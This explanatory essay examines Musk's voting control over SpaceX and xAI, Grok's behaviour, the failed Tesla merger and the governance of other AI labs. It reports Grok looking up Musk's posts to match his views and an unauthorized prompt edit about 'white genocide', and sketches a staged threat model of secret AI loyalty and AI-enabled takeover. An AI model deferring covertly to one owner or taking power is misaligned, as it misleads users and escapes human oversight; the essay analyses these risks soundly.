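The 3% minimum also applies to most shareholder proposals. SpaceX's bylaws require shareholders to take legal disputes to a Texas business court, or in some cases to arbitration, and prohibit jury trials and class actions. SpaceX acknowledges that some of these restrictions are untested.

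The charter also lets Musk and his other companies compete with SpaceX, and they have no duty to offer it opportunities first. Tesla shareholders sued him in 2024 for starting xAI while Tesla was also working on AI. If he started another AI laboratory outside SpaceX, SpaceX shareholders would find it much harder to bring a similar complaint.

SpaceX's spending shows why outsiders might want a say in it. Fortune (2026) reported that more than three-quarters of the proceeds from the listing were already committed, partly to repay debts owed to Valor, X Corp. and investors in xAI. That left less than $18 billion for building AI infrastructure. Some of the debt may have paid for xAI's computers, so repaying it was not necessarily a bad use of the money. But Valor is Gracias's firm, and he sits on a board that Musk can replace.

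SpaceX gives two main reasons for its arrangements. It says that Musk's leadership and vision are critical to its technology, and that protection from hostile takeovers lets it negotiate better terms with potential buyers. The first reason is credible, given what SpaceX has achieved under him, but it is a reason to want Musk as CEO, and shareholders who agreed could keep electing directors who supported him. The prospectus also lists the company's dependence on him as a risk and notes that he does not work there full time.

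The risk of a hostile takeover is a reason for some defense, but a company can discourage hostile bids without making its chief executive impossible to dismiss. A better argument for founder control is that a project such as a city on Mars may take decades, and ordinary investors might abandon it after a few bad years. That argument is reasonable for a rocket company but applies less well to Grok, which millions of people already use and which xAI can change overnight.

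Fortune described SpaceX's public shareholders as "just along for the ride to space." SpaceX had warned investors on the cover of its prospectus that Musk would be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes, and people still bought the shares.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Within days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Before replying, Grok searched X for what Musk had posted on the subject.

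Willison found no instruction to do this in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI adds to each conversation. His best guess was that the model had information about who built it and who owned the company, which led it to Musk's posts when a user asked for an opinion.

xAI gave a similar explanation on July 15. When users asked Grok what it thought, the company wrote, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said so that it could match the company's view. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis, and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

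The explanation is plausible and fits what Willison found. If it is right, nobody at xAI had decided that Grok should consult Musk's views, but those views could still have reached users without their knowledge because he was so closely identified with the company. Outsiders cannot check whether Grok's training also encouraged this behavior, because xAI published the prompts but not the training data.

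An earlier case involved a deliberate change. On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk, who grew up there, had often promoted the claim that white South Africans face genocide. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt, which it said broke its internal rules. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

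xAI did not name the person responsible, and there is no public evidence that Musk ordered the change. The new review process was a sensible response to an employee acting alone. It would do less to restrain the man who runs the company, since the reviewers work for him.

Musk has also intervened openly. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied on X that the answer was false and a "major fail", and that he was working on it. He says he wants Grok to seek the truth, but nothing in xAI's structure required him to persuade anyone else that the answer was wrong.

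### The merger talks with Tesla

Tesla's robots nearly came under the same kind of control. In June 2026, legal experts predicted that shareholders who objected to a merger of SpaceX and Tesla could do little about it, according to The Business Times' *Elon Musk's next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla* (2026). On October 20, Musk called a merger "a good idea" and disclosed that both companies had formed special committees, groups of directors who examine a deal on behalf of the company and its other shareholders. Musk pointed to the companies' overlapping work on robotics and chip design, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*.

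SpaceX said its committee would evaluate a possible combination, while Tesla said its committee would explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*.

Musk could have blocked a merger between SpaceX and Tesla, but he could not have approved one alone. SpaceX's charter requires Class B holders to approve certain mergers in a separate vote, which gave him a veto over such deals whatever SpaceX's committee recommended. At Tesla, he had about a fifth of the votes and would have needed half of all the shares, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla-SpaceX Merger Vote Would Need 50% of Shares* (2026) reported. Chittum (2026), in *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*, therefore identified Tesla's shareholders as the main obstacle.

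Musk's power in a merged SpaceX and Tesla would have depended on what kind of shares Tesla's owners received. Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026) puts the estimated combined value at about $3.4 trillion. A hypothetical deal could value SpaceX at $1.95 trillion and Tesla at $1.45 trillion, with SpaceX paying in about 9.8 billion new shares.

| What Tesla's shareholders receive | Musk's votes in the merged company |
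|---|---|
| Shares with one vote each | 74% |
| Shares with about five votes each, so that their votes match Tesla's part of the value | 56% |
| Shares with one vote each, and SpaceX's Class B loses its extra votes | 35% |

Estimates between about 56% and 74% can therefore all be reasonable, even if they start from the same prices. The highest figure is closest to SpaceX's existing rules, because the charter reserves new ten-vote shares for Musk's circle. Changing the relative value of the two companies, counting his options, or leaving out the shares he hasn't earned would also change the results.

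Any of these outcomes would have given Musk more than the 25% he had asked for at Tesla. He had also said that Tesla's shareholders should be able to overrule him. If the merged company had kept SpaceX's charter, they could not have done so, and he would have had secure control over the robots as well as Grok.

Musk did not mention the merger at Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Four days later the talks were over, and the Tesla and SpaceX committees had been "unable to reach agreement on the terms", including valuation, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2026). Tesla dissolved its committee. SpaceX did the same and announced that it would concentrate on its "stand-alone strategy and mission", according to a filing quoted by Inquisitr.

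The merger failed within seven weeks although Musk had publicly favored it, which is some evidence that the committees bargained seriously and did not just approve what he wanted. The filings do not show which side refused the other's price, or whether Musk had lost interest by then. For now, Tesla's other shareholders can still outvote him on decisions about its robots, but SpaceX's cannot outvote him on Grok.

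## Is this record consistent with his warnings about concentrated power?

Musk's record contradicts his broadest warning, that nobody should control AGI. It better fits his narrower claims that Google in particular should not control AGI and that a trustworthy competitor needs firm leadership to stand up to Google. He seems sincerely afraid of what other people would do with such power, and much less afraid of what he would do with it himself.

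### Three claims he could be making

Musk has never said which of these claims he means. In April 2016 he wrote that no one company or person should control AI, which, read literally, applies to everyone. The 2017 plan conflicts with that claim because it would have given him control of the new company with no date for giving it up. So do the proposal to put OpenAI inside Tesla, where the researchers would have answered to him, and the 2025 bid by a group he led. His position at SpaceX is the clearest conflict, because nobody else can remove him from the company that makes Grok.

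Two episodes fit the literal claim better. At Tesla he asked for a quarter of the votes and said others should still be able to overrule him. In April 2026 he asked the court to take power from OpenAI's leaders but did not request a seat or a vote for himself.

A defender could read "controlling AI" in the 2016 email as being the only one who has it, in which case Musk can run one laboratory among several without contradicting himself. There is some evidence that he thought this way at the time. In March 2016 Brockman showed him a draft reply to a *Wired* fact-checker, which argued that many AI agents of similar ability could "keep any one bad actor in check". Musk answered, "Sounds good," according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

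One test of the looser reading is whether Musk's projects increased or reduced the number of independent laboratories. He added two by helping to create OpenAI and then starting xAI. Putting OpenAI inside Tesla would have left the number about the same. But his 2025 bid for OpenAI could have put two of the leading laboratories under his control, and he invited Zuckerberg, who runs a third, to join it. The bid therefore conflicts with even the looser reading.

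The claim about Google explains the early episodes well: the attempt to buy DeepMind, the founding of OpenAI, and the hope that Tesla could become a counterweight. Musk's alarm was at least partly sincere. In February 2016, he privately told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", a line highlighted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

He was wary of other large companies too. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's cloud service. Musk wrote that the offer made him feel "nauseous". He accepted a later version, worth $50 million, that dropped the promotion and let either side leave at any time. He objected partly because he hated the idea of OpenAI looking like a marketing tool, but he also wanted it to be free to end a deal with a large company.

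Musk's fear of Google does not explain his later actions. By 2025 OpenAI was one of Google's strongest competitors, so a bid or lawsuit that weakened it would have helped Google. Fear of Google also does not explain why he wanted to control OpenAI himself, since it could have competed with Google under someone else.

The claim about firm leadership is consistent with nearly everything in Musk's record. If he thought that only a determined and trustworthy leader could hold off Google, and that he was that leader, he would have wanted the CEO post in 2017, the Tesla merger, more votes at Tesla and a secure position at SpaceX. But anyone who trusts himself can make this claim. Hassabis apparently reasoned similarly about his secluded project, and Musk condemned him for it. Firm leadership also requires a chief executive with real authority, but that person can still be subject to dismissal.

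### The case that he has been consistent

Musk's defenders can argue that xAI's existence matters more than who controls its votes, because no AI company can impose its will on the others while several have models of similar ability. Similarly, a country can have a free press even if every newspaper has a single owner, as long as there are many newspapers. A company with one decisive leader may also compete better. Karpathy warned in 2018 that outside investors could push a laboratory in the wrong directions, and a controlling owner can refuse them.

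Musk's written plans also called for OpenAI's board to grow until it could outvote him, and he asked for directors with a deep understanding of technology and "strong & sensible morals". In January 2018, when he had little power over the nonprofit, he complained that its board was "very weak" and wanted "highly credible people" to join it. He would have had less reason to ask for such directors if he had only wanted obedience.

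According to OpenAI, he also declined a stake in its for-profit arm in 2019. This is good evidence that money was not his main aim, but weaker evidence about whether he wanted power, because the stake would not have let him run the company. The refusal is also what one would expect if Altman is right that Musk avoided things he couldn't control.

Musk's best argument may be that formal safeguards have a poor record. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Helen Toner, one of those directors, testified that the board had been worried about Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight" (Associated Press, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout*, 2026).

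Musk came close to making this argument on the witness stand. Questioned by Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, he confirmed that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X are all for-profit companies and added that he considers them "socially beneficial". Asked why he had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI, he replied, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it." Ortutay (2026) reports the exchange in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*.

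On this view, a charter's value depends on the people who apply it, so the public is safer with a leader who cares about the danger than with a well-designed board that gives way. Denholm, the chair of Tesla's board, made a related argument when she told shareholders that Tesla needed Musk's vision. She worked with him, as Karpathy did in 2018, and few independent people argue this side. But the failure of OpenAI's board in 2023 is serious evidence against the idea that the right structure would be enough.

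### The case that he has not

Musk asked for the most control where he had the most freedom to set the terms. At Tesla, a listed company with millions of other owners, he asked for 25% of the votes, though he also said he would have accepted dual-class shares if the law had allowed them. At OpenAI in 2017, he needed his co-founders' agreement and offered them a board that might one day outvote him. At SpaceX, he had to bargain only with investors, who could either accept his terms or not buy the shares, and the company's charter protects him from dismissal.

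His restraint at Tesla and OpenAI is weaker evidence of consistency than it looks, because he may have been unable to get more control. He controlled SpaceX long before it had an AI business, and he might have wanted to protect that control for the sake of Mars alone. But SpaceX already owned xAI when it listed its shares, so he knew that the terms protecting his control would cover Grok.

In 2017, Brockman and Sutskever objected that good intentions may not last, and their objection applies to SpaceX as well. Musk accepted part of it when he said Tesla's board should be able to fire him if he went "crazy". A written limit on his control would have addressed much of the objection at OpenAI, but according to Altman, Musk refused one.

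Judge Gonzalez Rogers objected more bluntly during the 2026 trial. When Musk's lawyers wanted to discuss the danger of AI to humanity, she told them that "despite these risks" he was building a company in the same field. Ortutay reports that she also said people did not want to "put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". She was explaining why she would keep the subject out of the trial, not ruling on his character, but she had seen a tension that his lawyers would have had to explain to a jury.

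Another weakness of the newspaper argument is that it works only while the laboratories stay roughly equal and separate. If one pulls far ahead, competitors can no longer restrain its owner, and the only remaining checks are inside the company and in government. A person who took that possibility seriously would want many laboratories and somebody in each who can say no to the owner. Musk has helped increase the number of laboratories, but he has left nobody at SpaceX who can say no to him.

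### What a charge of hypocrisy can show

Even if Musk's conduct is hypocritical, that doesn't make his warning false. His reasons for fearing concentrated power would be just as strong or weak if someone else had given them. If anything, his conduct gives the warning some support, because it suggests that even a person who sees the danger clearly will want the power.

Musk's conduct is more useful as evidence of what he believes. He gave a charity $38 million and repeated his fears in private emails that he did not expect the public to read. He would have had little reason to do either if he never believed the warning and used it to attract recruits and embarrass Google, though he would still have wanted control.

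If he believed that nobody, himself included, could safely have such power, the donations and the private emails would make sense. But he would probably have accepted a time limit in 2017, and he would hardly have chosen a charter under which nobody else can dismiss him.

The record best fits the view that Musk sincerely fears this power in most people's hands but makes an exception for his own. That would explain why he gave money, lost sleep over DeepMind, and then asked to be in charge. The Associated Press reported that Altman described him similarly in court, as "fairly mercurial" and willing to trust only himself with decisions. Altman was his opponent, but Musk's own remark about being "burned" by a lack of control also supports this interpretation.

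If this explanation is right, Musk is more honest than his harshest critics allow, but his control is no safer. Most people who have wanted great power have thought they would use it well. Outsiders can learn very little from their confidence, because a leader who doesn't deserve trust may feel as sure as one who does. Outsiders have to rely on what they can check, such as whether anyone can remove Musk.

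### How control of a company could become power over a country

Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of Meta's votes for years, and governments still tax, regulate and sue the company, so voting control of a company is not the same as political power. Musk's warning about a few people taking over the world assumes that AI will change this, and there is a plausible account of how it could.

Anyone who seizes a country by force needs a lot of help. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the money moving, and engineers have to keep the power on. Coups often fail because too many of these people refuse. If AI could do their jobs, a small group would no longer need their consent, and an AI would refuse an illegal order only if someone had trained it to. The danger could build up in stages:

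1. A company's AI takes over most of its research, so that only a handful of employees know what the newest systems can do.
2. The company's leader makes those systems serve him personally. He might do it openly, by instructing them, or secretly, by having a few people train in a loyalty that outsiders cannot see.
3. Governments and armed forces adopt the systems because they work better than the people they replace.
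4. In a crisis, the leader gives an order that human staff would have refused.

Company governance matters most in the first two stages. A director who learns of a secret loyalty can demand an investigation, and a board that can dismiss the leader can stop him before any government depends on his product. By the last two stages, the state has to provide the main protection, for example through independent testing of the systems it buys.

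In 2025, Grok searched for Musk's opinions, and its instructions were changed without authorization. Both incidents showed, on a very small scale, some of the risks of concentrated control over AI. Users noticed them quickly because Grok was talking to them in public. They would have been much less likely to notice an AI's loyalty to one person if it affected only military systems or stayed hidden until a crisis.

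Nothing in the record suggests that Musk is planning anything like this. His question about who would influence Tesla's "robot army" even reflects the same worry, that whoever controls a company could come to control the use of force.

One critical reply is that people who worry about human coups distinguish too sharply between human and AI takeovers. To seize a country with AI, a leader would have to trust it with enormous power, and he could not have many people monitor it, because they might expose him. If the AI had its own aims, it could keep the power for itself. If it handed the power back to him, at least someone would have solved the problem of making AI obey. Reckless leaders would therefore raise the risk of losing control to AI as well as the risk of dictatorship.

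That reply is persuasive about how the risks are connected, but it gives no reason to worry less about a leader who succeeds. It also connects the two halves of Musk's "immortal dictator" remark, since a small group seeking dictatorial power might build an AI that becomes the dictator.

Another objection is that other companies would keep improving their own systems. If three competitors had systems nearly as strong, governments could use those systems to defend themselves and to inspect the suspect one. This is the best reason to think Musk's case for many laboratories has value. The argument would fail if one company's AI improved itself so quickly that the others fell far behind, which is also when control of that company would matter most.

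### How other AI companies compare

Many other founders also have unusual voting power. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The leading AI companies differ more in who can dismiss the person in charge.

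| Company and chief executive | Votes held | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI: Elon Musk | Musk, 82.3% | Only Musk himself |
| Tesla: Elon Musk | Musk, 19.9% | The board, which other shareholders can replace over several elections |
| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, about 61% | The board, but he can replace the directors |
| Alphabet, owner of Google: Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52% together | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
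| OpenAI: Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the equity and the right to choose every director | The company's board, or the Foundation by changing that board |
| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | Seven co-founders, 50.1% together on most matters | The board, most of which an independent trust elects |

Zuckerberg's position is closest to Musk's. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* describes a shareholder proposal to give every share one vote, which won 26.5% of the vote in May 2026, according to *Meta AGM Results*. Attendance figures from Meta (2026) suggest that if Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, at least three-quarters of the other votes were in favor. Meta's directors can dismiss Zuckerberg, however, while SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk. The difference may be small in practice, because Zuckerberg could install a new board and return,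 but he would have to do so publicly.

Google has been Musk's main worry for more than a decade, yet its founders have less control over it than he has over SpaceX. Page and Brin together control 52% of Alphabet's votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Neither has a majority alone, so the other shareholders would decide if the two disagreed. Both sit on the board, but neither is chief executive. Musk once asked whether a few people at Google should control AGI without oversight. SpaceX does worse by that test because Musk alone controls it.

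The OpenAI Foundation can choose the company's directors. Its safety committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds, under an agreement with California's attorney general, Stokel-Walker reports. No published rule gives anyone outside Musk's control a similar power over Grok.

OpenAI's arrangement has weaknesses too. Altman, or someone he designates, normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". To reduce this problem, OpenAI has the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sit only on the Foundation's board. Brockman and Sutskever, who had doubts about Musk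 in 2017, also questioned Altman's motives.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI leaders, listed its shares in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors, through a single share with no economic value. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both powers.

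Anthropic's seven co-founders have more voting power relative to their ownership than Musk has at SpaceX. Lichtenberg reports that they each own about 240 million ordinary shares, or roughly a tenth of the company in total. They hold 50.1% of the votes, about five times their share of ownership, while Musk's share of the votes is about twice his share of ownership. New shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that as few as four of the seven can decide how to cast those votes.

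But Amodei cannot use those votes to protect his job the way Musk can. He would need three other founders to agree with him, and even then they would choose only three of the seven directors. The other four, whom the trust elects, could dismiss him.

That protection depends on the trust being independent and keeping its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was empty and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tied vote. That left three trust directors and three others, so Amodei could have settled any deadlock. The trust's founding agreement is not public.

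Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company largely as they like, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped pick the first trustees. Anthropic's structure therefore still requires trusting particular people, though more of them than SpaceX's does.

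The companies also differ in how long founders can keep their power. Shareholder proposals at Meta and Alphabet would have phased out the extra votes within about seven years, but both failed. Anthropic's founder share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the group for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust would then still elect most of the board, and directors would serve staggered three-year terms. The founder share could last for decades, so this is a much weaker limit than the two or three years that Brockman and Sutskever wanted in 2017, but Musk's ten-vote shares have no such limit.
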